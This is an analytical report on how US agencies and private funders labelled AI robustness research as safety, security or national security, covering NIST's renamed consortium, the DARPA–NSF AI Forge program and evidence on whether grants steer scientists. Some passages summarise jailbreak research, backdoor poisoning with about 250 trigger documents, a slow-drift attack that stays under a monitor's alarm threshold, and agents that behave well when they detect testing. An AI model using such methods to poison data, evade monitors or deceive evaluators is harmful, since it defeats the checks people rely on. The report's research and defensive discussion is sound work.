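| What happened to the area | Areas |
|---|---|
| Dropped | AI safety; trustworthy AI; responsible AI; red teaming; human-AI teaming and interaction; socio-technical methods; fairness |
| Added | Security vulnerabilities |
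| Kept, among others | Metrology; governance; testing, evaluation, validation and verification; explainability and interpretability |

In 2023, a researcher who worked on adversarial examples could have offered NIST expertise in AI safety. The closest item on NIST's list of expertise today is security vulnerabilities, which is roughly how the NSF categorized the subject in 2017.

The page also uses "super intelligence" in many places where the 2023 notice had "AI", so members now help to build "a measurement science for super intelligence". The wording follows Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies use the new term, and is not a claim about how capable the systems are. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported the order and pointed out that scientists use the term for AI that surpasses people at every mental task.

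### Who is still a member

The current list, which NIST updated in October 2026, is shorter than the first one but more academic.

| | February 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries on the list | about 225 | about 190 |
| University entries | 38 | 44 |
| Separate institutions among them | 36 | 41 |
| Winners of the first NSF safety grants | 3 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

Eight of the original institutions have left, including Stanford, Princeton, New York University and USC. Thirteen have joined, including two from outside the US, Queen Mary University of London and the University of Genoa. Berkeley, Penn, Virginia and Virginia Tech are now members, and each had a share in one of the first NSF safety grants. The membership list doesn't show whether the researchers who held those grants take part.

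NIST gives no reasons for the departures. Some universities may have objected to the new direction, while others may have missed an email or not finished their legal review of the amendment. Two Six Labs, which built GARD's testbed, is also on the new list, so NIST can draw on some of the expertise that DARPA paid for.

### A badge or a working link

In 2024, membership was little more than a credential that universities could get with almost no effort. They applied with a short letter, NIST did not rank their research, and they could announce that they were helping to make AI safe before their staff had done anything. Very little in the public record contradicts this.

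Membership in the renamed consortium is less useful as a badge, because NIST has ruled out most of the ways members could use it. The amended agreement limits members' public statements about the consortium to one set text, and NIST has warned that it will "take appropriate action" against members who go further. The text mentions "innovative and secure development and use of AI" but not safety, and adds that NIST does not endorse products. Members can repost NIST's own announcements, but must send NIST drafts of outside pieces such as op-eds for clearance. An announcement like USC's would now break the rules. Neither the consortium's new name nor the permitted statement helps a university present its robustness research as AI safety.

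The work itself remains, and two of the six new task groups are close to robustness. One is writing "zero drafts", early versions of testing standards that NIST will pass to the private bodies that write the final ones. The other, a joint effort with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, studies false information, leaks, bad reasoning and "susceptibility to attack" in language models. It aims to let intelligence analysts use the models with confidence, which adds another purpose for robustness to attack.

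A seat in the first group could matter more to a robustness researcher than a modest grant. Suppose a draft standard required companies to report how often attackers got past a chatbot's refusals, but not how many attempts they made or what they knew about the model. A company could then make ten weak attempts and report a rate of zero. If the researcher persuaded the group to require both details, every company following the standard would have to disclose them, whereas companies could ignore the same advice in a published paper.

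Universities could influence standards through the consortium, and NIST has run similar consortia in other fields for years. But companies far outnumber universities on the member list, and the companies would have to meet any stricter test. There is no public example yet of a university member changing a standard this way, and the new task groups have had only a few months to work.

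## How does AI Forge, the joint DARPA and NSF program, describe robustness work?

DARPA and the NSF created AI Forge to fund university research that would make AI dependable enough for soldiers and intelligence analysts. Robustness is one of its three original subjects, along with interpretability (understanding why a model does what it does) and control (keeping a model's behavior within what people intend). DARPA's June 2026 report setting out the research, *AI Forge*, does not contain the word "safety", although several of its topics come from AI safety.

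### From one line in a White House plan to 15 challenges

In July 2025 the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, which recommended a program led by DARPA, with the NSF and CAISI (the renamed AI Safety Institute), "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". The administration's reason was that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes the model risky to use in defence.

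While officials were still drafting the plan, the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, urged the White House and the NSF in *Emerging Technology* to make "AI assurance and security" a research priority, and named DARPA as an agency with useful expertise. So at least one group that wanted this research funded was already using a name without "safety" in it.

In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA says the participants agreed on the problems, which became the 15 challenges in the June report, five for each subject. DARPA doesn't mention universities among the participants, so the people who would do the research apparently had little say in choosing it.

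In the report, DARPA argues that the government should pay for this work because companies neglect it. DARPA says national security needs AI that works when lives are at stake and when events move too fast for people to supervise, but that this has no "immediate commercial payoff". The NSF safety program's investigators had made almost the same economic argument in 2025, but about safety rather than national security.

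NSF announced the program in nearly the same words as DARPA. Its spokesman was Erwin Gianchandani, head of the directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships. That directorate exists to advance American competitiveness. NSF's 2023 safety program was in a different directorate, computer science.

### How a university gets the money

DARPA began with a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), which gave universities three weeks in June to describe their AI research and rank the three subjects by interest. Each university could send only one response, which a senior official had to authorise. DARPA also asked about ties to defence companies, capacity for classified research, and whether the university had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of selection.

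Universities then had to collect this information from their own staff. CU Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026) asked faculty to say which of the three subjects their work supported, and to summarise past achievements that showed expertise in them, in at most 250 words. It used the NSF's definitions of the subjects word for word. Because "adversarial robustness" was one of the options, researchers who worked on adversarial examples could have placed their work easily, while the choice would probably have been less obvious for those who studied sensors in fog.

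DARPA received nearly 130 responses. GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, listed 129 participating institutions in August on its page *About AI Forge*. These are probably mostly the universities that responded, so the number shows wide interest but little commitment. The list includes 12 of the 15 universities that shared the first NSF safety grants (all but Princeton, South Carolina and Augusta) and the three with the best-documented GARD awards (Southern California, Maryland and the Toyota institute in Chicago). It doesn't show whether the same researchers are involved.

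Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the competition. It collects five-page abstracts and passes them to a governing council, which invites some teams to a Pitch Day and then picks the winners. The winners sign subcontracts with Riverside, work for 12 months and demonstrate their results to the council. The NSF would have sent such proposals to outside scientists for written reviews.

DARPA had told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first cycle capped them at $1.5 million, including overhead but not cloud computing. The NSF's largest safety grants had the same cap but could last four years, so a winning AI Forge team can spend about four times as much per year. The lead researcher must spend at least a fifth of their working time on the project.

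Some of the rules narrow the field:

- A university may submit one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. If it sends more, only the first that meets the requirements counts.
- Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part, but need approval before the pitch.
- National laboratories and university-affiliated defence research centres can't participate. SABER, DARPA's program to attack military AI, depends on such places.
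- Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence.

The last rule and the program's "fundamental research" status make AI Forge more open than SABER. A robustness group can publish what it finds, as GARD's teams did.

### Where the program stood in late 2026

The first cycle had closed by the end of August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. The forum's public pages listed no awards by late November, so either the winners were still negotiating or nobody had announced them. Its home page still gave 23 October as the release date for the next schedule.

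In October, when the Pentagon announced an agreement to work more closely with the NSF, it described AI Forge as a $40 million program but didn't say how many years the sum covers. At the first cycle's award cap, $40 million would fund at most 26 projects, and fewer after paying for Riverside and computing. DARPA expected "several" awards a year. The $40 million is still twice the planned budget of the NSF's safety program.

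CAISI, the third partner, signed agreements in 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, often on versions with weakened safeguards. It has since become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that the administration would move three of the center's senior officials. By 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House.

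One of the 15 challenges is to create standard tests that certification officials can trust, which matters for robustness. NIST would be the natural agency to turn such tests into public standards, but its AI center is no longer publishing.

### What counts as robustness

In the report, DARPA defines adversarial robustness as a system's ability to keep its "integrity and intended performance" under deliberate attack, which excludes accidents. Unfamiliar conditions with no attacker come up mostly under control, where DARPA wants models that notice when they can't handle a situation and stop to ask a person. AI Forge covers both attacks and accidents, though under different headings, whereas the NSF's 2023 safety call left out attackers. The lane-keeping team from earlier could propose its work on stickers under robustness or its work on rain under control, but its university would have to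 choose one.

GARD had also dealt only with attackers, but with simpler ones:

| | GARD (2019) | AI Forge robustness challenges (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What teams protect | Models that classify images, sound and video | Large general-purpose models, agents, groups of agents, and systems that keep learning |
| The attacker | Alters inputs or training data | Also probes the system, learns from each attempt, and may itself be an AI |
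| Attacks used for testing | Published ones | Ones that adapt to the defence |
| Numerical targets | Yes, for each phase | None |
| Length | 48 months | 12 months per project |

DARPA wants to get beyond "static, model-centric defenses", a fair description of much of what GARD funded. The report also reflects the lesson of Carlini's attacks by treating an attacker who adapts as the normal case.

An automated attacker can get past a strong defence by making many attempts quickly. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and an AI makes 2,000 attempts a second, it gets through in five seconds on average. A defence that is a hundred times better raises the average to a little over eight minutes. A score based on single attempts would show a hundredfold improvement, but the attacker would still get in before most security teams noticed. DARPA therefore asks for defences that recognise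 the probing and respond to it, for example by slowing the attacker down.

DARPA describes success here as raising an attacker's costs. If an attempt costs a tenth of a cent, the better defence raises the average price of a break-in from $10 to $1,000. That is a modest aim, but DARPA is more ambitious about groups of cooperating agents. It wants designs that are "architecturally incapable of being manipulated" into catastrophic failure, even when an enemy controls some of the agents. Nobody knows how to do that for a single chatbot, and a team would have 12 months to do it for a group.

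Two of the challenges concern corrupted data. GARD had covered poisoning too, but DARPA now assumes that nobody can check all the text in an internet-sized training set, and notes that a small, constant number of bad files can be enough to poison a model. It is probably referring to a 2025 experiment by Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They hid a trigger phrase in about 250 documents and trained models of different sizes on them. The trigger made the models produce gibberish, and 250 documents worked about as well on a model with 13 billion parameters as on one with 600 million, although the larger model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text. Adding clean data therefore doesn't dilute the poison. DARPA asks for ways to limit how much any one part of the data can affect a model, and for tests that reveal a backdoor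 when nobody can find the files that caused it.

The other data challenge is about systems that keep learning in use, a concern of DARPA's since Assured Autonomy, but this time the worry is an enemy who feeds the system bad data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone updates its vehicle recogniser every day, and a monitor raises an alarm if the day's images differ from the previous day's by more than 1 unit on some scale. Autumn leaves shift the images by 0.2 units a day. An attacker who adds 0.3 a day stays well under the limit but moves the training data by 9 units in a month. If engineers lower the limit to 0.1, the leaves alone would set off the alarm every day. A good monitor would have to consider the kind of change as well as its size, so DARPA asks for methods that separate "benign distribution shift" from an attack.

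Securing continual learning may be the most useful problem in the robustness section for university researchers, because it joins two subjects that the agencies had funded separately. DARPA is also least cautious on this problem. The report states that the benefits of continual learning "outweigh the risks", so teams are to secure it rather than study whether to use it at all.

### How often the report uses "safety" and "security"

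Leaving out the cover, the June report uses the main terms this often:

| Term | Times |
|---|---|
| safety | 0 |
| unsafe | 1 |
| national security | 14 |
| security in any other phrase | 8, plus "cybersecurity" once |
| reliable, reliably, reliability | 13 |

The word "unsafe" appears once, in reference to AI agents' use of tools. "Mission" and "missions" are about as common as "national security", often in warnings that safeguards must not interfere with the mission. For example, sandboxes must contain an agent "without degrading mission effectiveness". The request for information doesn't contain "safety" either.

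DARPA mostly pairs security with reliability, as in its hope that American AI systems will be "as secure and reliable as they are capable." Security concerns attacks by adversaries, and reliability concerns everything else that can go wrong. Together they cover most of what the NSF meant by "safe" in 2023.

A word count is weak evidence about the research, though, and the descriptions of the problems are a better guide. By June 2026 the administration had removed "safety" from the names of both the institute and its consortium, so an official who wanted to fund safety research would have had good reason to avoid the word.

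### Whether the safety agenda survived

AI Forge covers many long-standing AI safety concerns under other names. The report warns about "goal misgeneralization", the failure of the game-playing agent that ran past its coin, and "internal misalignment", in which an agent's goals diverge from those of the people who run it. DARPA wants tests for deception, and for agents that behave well because they have worked out that they are being tested. It also wants to prepare for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". The NSF's 2023 call had "Safe" in its title but only one clear phrase about these concerns. At least one group of alignment researchers circulated the request for information and welcomed it as a way to get alignment research into government and military systems.

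The argument that only security survived is based on whom the research is meant to protect. The NSF's safety call had covered hospitals and courts, but the AI Forge report is about operators, commanders and the officials who approve systems. It doesn't mention patients, pedestrians, people whom an algorithm turns down for a loan, or unfair treatment. Apart from the NSF and CAISI, the government sponsors on the forum's list are all military or intelligence bodies. DARPA hypothesizes that the research will speed up adoption by companies and federal agencies. On its program page, DARPA also offers AI companies a way to "expand national security credibility".

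An armed drone shows how the two accounts differ. A drone that picks its own targets because training gave it the wrong goal fails by every standard in the report and by any ordinary idea of safety. A drone that does exactly what its operator wants and resists jamming and tampering is still secure, reliable and under control, even if it kills civilians because the operator chose a bad target. Research on the first failure has survived and probably has better funding than before. The report does not cover the second, but most technical AI safety research barely addressed it either, since it also concentrated on whether a system does what its operators intend.

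The claim that only security survived is too strong as a description of the technical research but about right as a description of its purpose. A robustness researcher worried about losing control of advanced AI could work on most of these challenges without misrepresenting their motives, but one concerned with hospitals would have to present the work as something else or apply elsewhere.

The second list of challenges, which GovSignals showed on the forum's home page in late November, supports the same judgement. Only two of its nine challenges are about robustness, down from five of 15 in the first list. Both are about defending and restoring "mission" capability when an enemy adapts or breaks in. Poisoned data, cooperating agents and continual learning no longer have their own headings. Control now includes overseeing AI that does research by itself, which is another safety worry. DARPA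 has also added a fourth subject, "AI Assurance", on how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change, which is nearly what Neema wanted in 2017.

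## Did the calls change the research or only its description?

Many of the same robustness techniques appeared under each label the agencies used. Three explanations fit this pattern. The funding may have led researchers to work on problems they would not otherwise have studied. Researchers may have relabelled work they were already doing. Or the agencies may have been following a change that had started without them.

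Suppose the lane-keeping team from earlier had proved by 2022 that faint changes to a camera image cannot push its car out of the lane, and then won an NSF safety grant. If the NSF steered the team, the grant led it to start simulating rain and worn paint. If the team relabelled its work, it went on proving the same theorem but replaced the word "attacker" with "camera noise". If the NSF was following existing research, this team and others like it had been simulating rain since 2021, and some of them never applied for the money.

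| | Steering | Relabelling | Following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Change after the grant | Stay the same | Change before the call, even among people who never apply |
| Methods | New tools or experiments | Same tools | New tools across the whole field |
| Venues | Papers at new conferences | Same conferences | The conferences themselves change subject |
| Abstracts | New words for new work | New words for old work | New words before the call |

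Each explanation could be true of different people, or of different projects in one laboratory.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The best estimate of what it costs to steer scientists toward particular topics comes from medicine. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The NIH mostly lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also runs competitions on narrow subjects, such as brain tumours in children, and sets aside $2 million to $3 million for each competition.

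To isolate the effect of the money, Kyle Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Myers found that the winners published more than the losers and that their papers were closer to the subject of the competition. Grants can therefore steer scientists' research, though both effects faded after four to five years.

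Myers then used scientists' decisions about whether to enter competitions to estimate how much money it takes to change what they study. The further a competition is from a scientist's past papers, the more that scientist has to change to compete, so the sums that attract distant scientists indicate how much money they need to make the move. To change what they study by 30%, scientists would have to expect roughly $4 million, much more than the NIH's common grants pay.

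Even small changes in research topic are expensive. The appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* gives three possible next projects, spaced one standard deviation apart, for a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys: a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys, a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV, and a method for tracking genetic changes in such viruses. Most outsiders would call all of these the same subject, yet a change of one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of the 2018 working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at an extra $1 million per year.

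If quadrupling the usual sum adds $1 million a year, the usual sum is about $333,000 a year and the quadrupled sum about $1.33 million. Averaged over their full terms, the NSF's safety grants paid at most $267,000 a year for Foundation projects and $375,000 for Synergy projects. By Myers's figures, that would pay for the project a scientist was going to do next anyway, but would not move anyone a single step. AI Forge's largest awards, at $1.5 million for 12 months, exceed the quadrupled sum. But Myers counts expected money, so a one-in-four chance of winning $1.5 million is worth only $375,000.

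Getting researchers to change topics probably costs less in machine learning than in medicine. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while a machine learning group that switches from photographs to chatbots can keep most of its computers and some of its code. Even so, the cost would have to be several times lower than in medicine for the NSF's safety grants to move many researchers far from their earlier work.

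Money also mattered much less in deciding who applied than how close a scientist's past work was to the competition's subject. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) found that scientists in the closest 1% were by far the most likely to enter, and that being in this group had an effect roughly 100 times larger than being at the 80th percentile. The NSF's safety program also seems to have attracted mainly people already close to its subject, since engineers and verification researchers won most of the grants.

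### Whether winning makes the difference

In Sweden, researchers who applied to targeted calls moved their research towards the subject of the call more than similar researchers who never applied, and winners and losers moved at a similar rate. Mancuso and Broström (2026) reported this in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, which examined 21 calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research between 2011 and 2018. The foundation funded 152 of the 1,234 applications it received.

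One explanation is that people spend months writing a proposal and keep the ideas and collaborators they gained even if it is rejected. Another is that they applied because their research was already moving in that direction. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have settled which explanation is correct.

They measured similarity from the wording of titles and abstracts, so a researcher who kept the same experiments but borrowed the funder's vocabulary would also appear to have changed topic. Myers had a better measure, because the National Library of Medicine gives medical papers subject headings that the authors don't choose. Computer science has nothing comparable, so a study of robustness research that relied on abstracts could easily mistake new wording for a change in the research.

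Interviews can show whether researchers changed their work or only how they described it. In *The art of getting funded*, Laudel (2006) interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, who relied increasingly on outside grants as their universities' own budgets shrank. The physicists had developed strategies for choosing funders and adapting to them, and adapting affected the research itself, including its quality and how innovative it was.

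*Governing Science*, a 2016 review by Gläser and Laudel, concludes that "window dressing" plays an important part in winning grants but that funders' priorities affect the research too. It also describes the opposite of relabelling, in which new work is done under an old description. Reviewers favour proposals that build on an applicant's past work, so researchers sometimes "bootleg" money from an existing grant to start something new. For example, a professor might study chatbots for a year on a grant whose abstract mentions only photographs.

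The same call can also have different effects in different places. Gläser and Laudel cite a 1996 comparison in which Canadian scientists used national priority programs as another way to fund their existing research, while Dutch scientists used them to expand in the directions the government wanted. The Dutch had more core funding and could afford to add new work. An American professor who pays doctoral students out of grants is probably closer to the Canadian position.

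Researchers can try to change the funder instead. Laudel's *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (2023) lists "changing the resource environment" as one of four kinds of response, alongside adapting the content of research. The 2022 email campaign for an NSF safety topic was an attempt to change the funder.

### Three investigators and a comparison

Researchers funded under more than one label are the most useful for testing the three explanations. The cases here are investigators on the NSF's first safety grants whose earlier research had support from DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, with at most one from each project. They are Hoang-Dung Tran at Nebraska, and Rajeev Alur and George Pappas on separate projects at Penn. The main evidence is in the acknowledgements of papers, so others may qualify.

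No university with a well-documented GARD award received money from the first safety grants, so this report includes Tom Goldstein of Maryland, who had GARD funding, as a comparison.

Tran's work is the clearest case of relabelling. In 2020, at Vanderbilt, Tran and colleagues published a method for calculating the reachable sets of image classifiers and presented the problem as one of adversarial attacks. The abstract for the safety grant, which Tran shared with Weiming Xiang at Augusta, is about protecting systems from "accidental failures". Both projects use the same kind of mathematics.

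The plan for the safety project also included "quantitative" assessment, but Tran and colleagues had presented a method for this at a conference in May 2023, too early for the grant to have paid for it. The conferences were still mostly on verification and hybrid systems, which combine software with physical motion.

In 2020 the Vanderbilt group tested its software on a mathematical model of a car's cruise control. A later award was for tests on small race cars. If that award belongs to this project, the NSF's validation requirement may have led to an experiment that a verification group would otherwise have skipped.

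Alur and Pappas were using the word "safety" before the NSF call. Both co-wrote the 2019 paper on Verisig, a tool that DARPA helped fund, and the paper's title refers to verifying "safety properties". The same year, Alur, Kishor Jothimurugan and Osbert Bastani published a language for describing a robot's task, such as reaching one place and then another while avoiding obstacles, which software turns into rewards for reinforcement learning. Penn's later safety project has "Specification-guided" and "Safe Reinforcement Learning" in its title. The project's other main component, conformal prediction, is closely related to methods that Bastani and colleagues at Penn had been publishing since 2020. Combining conformal prediction with specification-guided learning is new research, but in Myers's terms it is a short step.

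Pappas changed subject the most, but the NSF's safety call probably did not cause the change. In October 2023, before the NSF announced the grants, Pappas and colleagues published two papers on jailbreaks. In one, a second language model wrote the prompts, as in the automated red-teaming that NIST's guide describes, and often succeeded within 20 attempts. The other adapted randomised smoothing, the noise-and-vote defence from the section on GARD, to text by changing random characters in copies of a prompt. Both papers are about adversaries, a subject the safety program excluded.

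Goldstein's research moved in the same direction at the same time. In 2018, before DARPA published the GARD call, Goldstein's group showed how to poison a classifier with correctly labelled training images. The group's GARD project continued that work. In September 2023 the group tested whether the standard defences for images, including adversarial training, would also protect chatbots against jailbreaks. The paper's title refers to "aligned" language models, a term from AI safety, while its abstract begins with their security vulnerabilities.

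A researcher with a forthcoming federal safety grant and one with federal security money took up the same problem within about a month of each other. This suggests a common cause, most likely chatbots.

These cases are biased towards continuity. People who had already worked on assurance for DARPA were the least likely to need a new subject to win a safety grant, and the rule for selecting cases excludes anyone whom the NSF drew in from further away. Sharon Li at Wisconsin, for example, moved during her grant from work on unfamiliar objects on the road to work on made-up answers from language models. The grant could have steered her towards the new subject, although many researchers without a safety grant were making similar moves.

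### What else changed between 2022 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three months before the NSF published its safety call and six months before applications closed. By then companies were training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, so an attack could do more than make an image classifier mislabel a picture. It could get a chatbot to give instructions for making a weapon, which people in AI safety regard as a safety failure. Robustness researchers could therefore work on safety while solving much the same search problem as before.

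Zico Kolter, who had spent years on provable defences for image classifiers, was working on language models before the NSF had made any safety awards. In July 2023 he, Andy Zou and colleagues published "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models", which showed that adding a string of odd characters to a harmful request could make a chatbot comply.

Open Philanthropy, a private funder, had applied the safety label to this research even earlier. From 2021 it gave professors grants for adversarial robustness, which it treated as a way to make advanced AI safer. The recipients included Dawn Song and David Wagner at Berkeley, who received a few hundred thousand dollars each, and Aleksander Mądry at MIT, who received more. At the same time, Song was an investigator at the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, which the NSF was funding as cybersecurity, so the two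 funders were supporting the same expertise under different labels. In 2023, the program that Open Philanthropy and the NSF ran together left adversaries out.

Open Philanthropy announced a much larger call of its own, *Request for Proposals* (2025). It planned to spend about $40 million over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, and listed 21 research areas under five headings. The first heading, adversarial machine learning, had five areas, and Open Philanthropy starred four of them as favourites, including jailbreaks and backdoors.

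Applicants first had to submit only 300 words, but Open Philanthropy warned that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its own concerns about AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. That creates a temptation to relabel work, just as a compulsory Rationale section does. Open Philanthropy also said it had seen many researchers "switch into safety research and produce impactful work" over the previous few years. This is a claim that researchers changed direction, but Open Philanthropy gave no numbers and had paid for some of the switching.

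The 2025 call came too late to have affected anything that happened from 2022 to 2024. It is better evidence of how far the subject had developed by 2025.

Companies also funded safety research. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropic donors, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. In December OpenAI offered another $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and told applicants they needed no experience in the subject. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed six programs from four other organisations that funded similar work.

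| Source | Label | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARD, three university awards | Defence against deception | $11 million | 2020 to 2024 |
| NSF cybersecurity program, all topics | Cybersecurity | $69 million a year | From the 2021 call |
| NSF safety program, with Open Philanthropy | Safety | $20 million | Fiscal years 2023 and 2024 |
| AI Safety Fund and OpenAI grants | Safety | Over $20 million | Announced late 2023 |
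| Open Philanthropy's own call | Safety | About $40 million | Five months of 2025 |
| AI Forge | National security | $40 million | Not stated |

The federal government was a minor funder of research labeled as safety. The two industry-backed funds alone matched the NSF program's entire funding within two months of the program's first awards, and Open Philanthropy planned to spend in 2025 at about ten times the program's monthly rate. The government spent more under the other labels, though nobody has published what share of the cybersecurity budget went to machine learning. The table also leaves out what companies spent on salaries, and many doctoral students who had learned to attack image classifiers went to work for those companies.

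This other money also weakened the NSF's exclusion of adversaries. Gläser and Laudel report that American research on human embryonic stem cells declined after the Bush administration restricted federal money for it in 2001. Output recovered after 2003 because researchers at elite universities had other funds and others worked with colleagues abroad. A robustness researcher who wanted to study jailbreaks in 2023 had it easier, since the NSF's own cybersecurity program would consider the proposal.

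The evidence suggests that chatbots did the most to change what attack researchers worked on, and that private funders did more than federal ones to get that work called safety. The verification researchers who won most of the NSF's safety grants mostly kept their problems and methods, but the call changed how they described them. Cases where a call changed the direction of the research are hardest to find, though the race car work at Nebraska and Augusta may be one.

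### What the public record leaves out

The NSF does not publish the proposals it declines, so people outside the agency can't tell whether rejected applicants to the safety program did the same research without the money. Mancuso and Broström could compare funded and rejected applicants because the Swedish foundation gave them all of its applications.

Award abstracts are also weak evidence of what researchers think, because investigators and program officers can both revise them before the NSF publishes them. The "SLES:" at the start of a title is no evidence that the applicant believed the work was AI safety, because the NSF required it. DARPA's awards usually have no comparable public abstract, so scholars have to rely on contract records and press releases.

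Papers are more reliable, but they often list several funders for one experiment. If a paper lists a safety grant, a security grant and a gift from a company, a reader can't tell which of them paid for a given part of the work.

### A study that could separate the explanations

Someone with access to the NSF's files could do a much better study by comparing the winners with applicants who only just missed, since reviewers rated the two groups almost equally, and with similar researchers who never applied. The study would cover all three groups' papers starting in about 2018, well before the call.

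The study would also have to score the wording and the experiments separately. One group of readers could code the abstracts for terms such as "safety" and "attack". Another group, who never saw the titles, abstracts or introductions, could code what the system was in each experiment, what changed in its inputs, and whether the experiment included a search for the worst case. If the calls steered the research, the winners' experiments should change more than the near-misses' experiments. If the work was merely relabelled, only the wording should change. If the NSF was following the field, the experiments of all three groups should change together, starting before February 2023.

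The NSF's exclusion of adversaries allows a sharper test. ChatGPT and private safety money both pushed researchers towards studying attacks, while the safety grants pushed the other way, so a shift away from attacks among the winners would be hard to blame on anything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of papers with an attacker in the experiments rises from 40% to 60% among the near-misses and from 40% to 45% among the winners. The effect of the grant is then

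$$(45 - 40) - (60 - 40) = -15 \text{ percentage points}$$

The general rush towards jailbreaks affects both groups, so comparing them cancels it out. If the gap between them appeared in the abstracts but not in the experiments, the winners would have stopped mentioning attackers without changing their research.

The safety program is too small for this on its own. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

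$$n = \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each group. A medium-sized difference of half a standard deviation takes 63. With the eleven first-round projects as the unit, the study would miss anything much smaller than 1.2 standard deviations, which would be a huge effect. The researchers would have to pool dozens of NSF calls on different subjects and ask how targeted calls work in general.

The NSF could also run an experiment. The think tank IFP has proposed that the NSF and the NIH each set up a unit of five to ten researchers who could see application data and run randomised trials of how the agencies award money. Such a unit could draw lots among proposals that reviewers rated about equally. It could also randomise the wording of a call, asking half the applicants to a robustness program to explain how their work bears on safety and the other half how it bears on security. If the two groups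 described their research differently for a year but then published the same experiments, the wording would have changed only the description.
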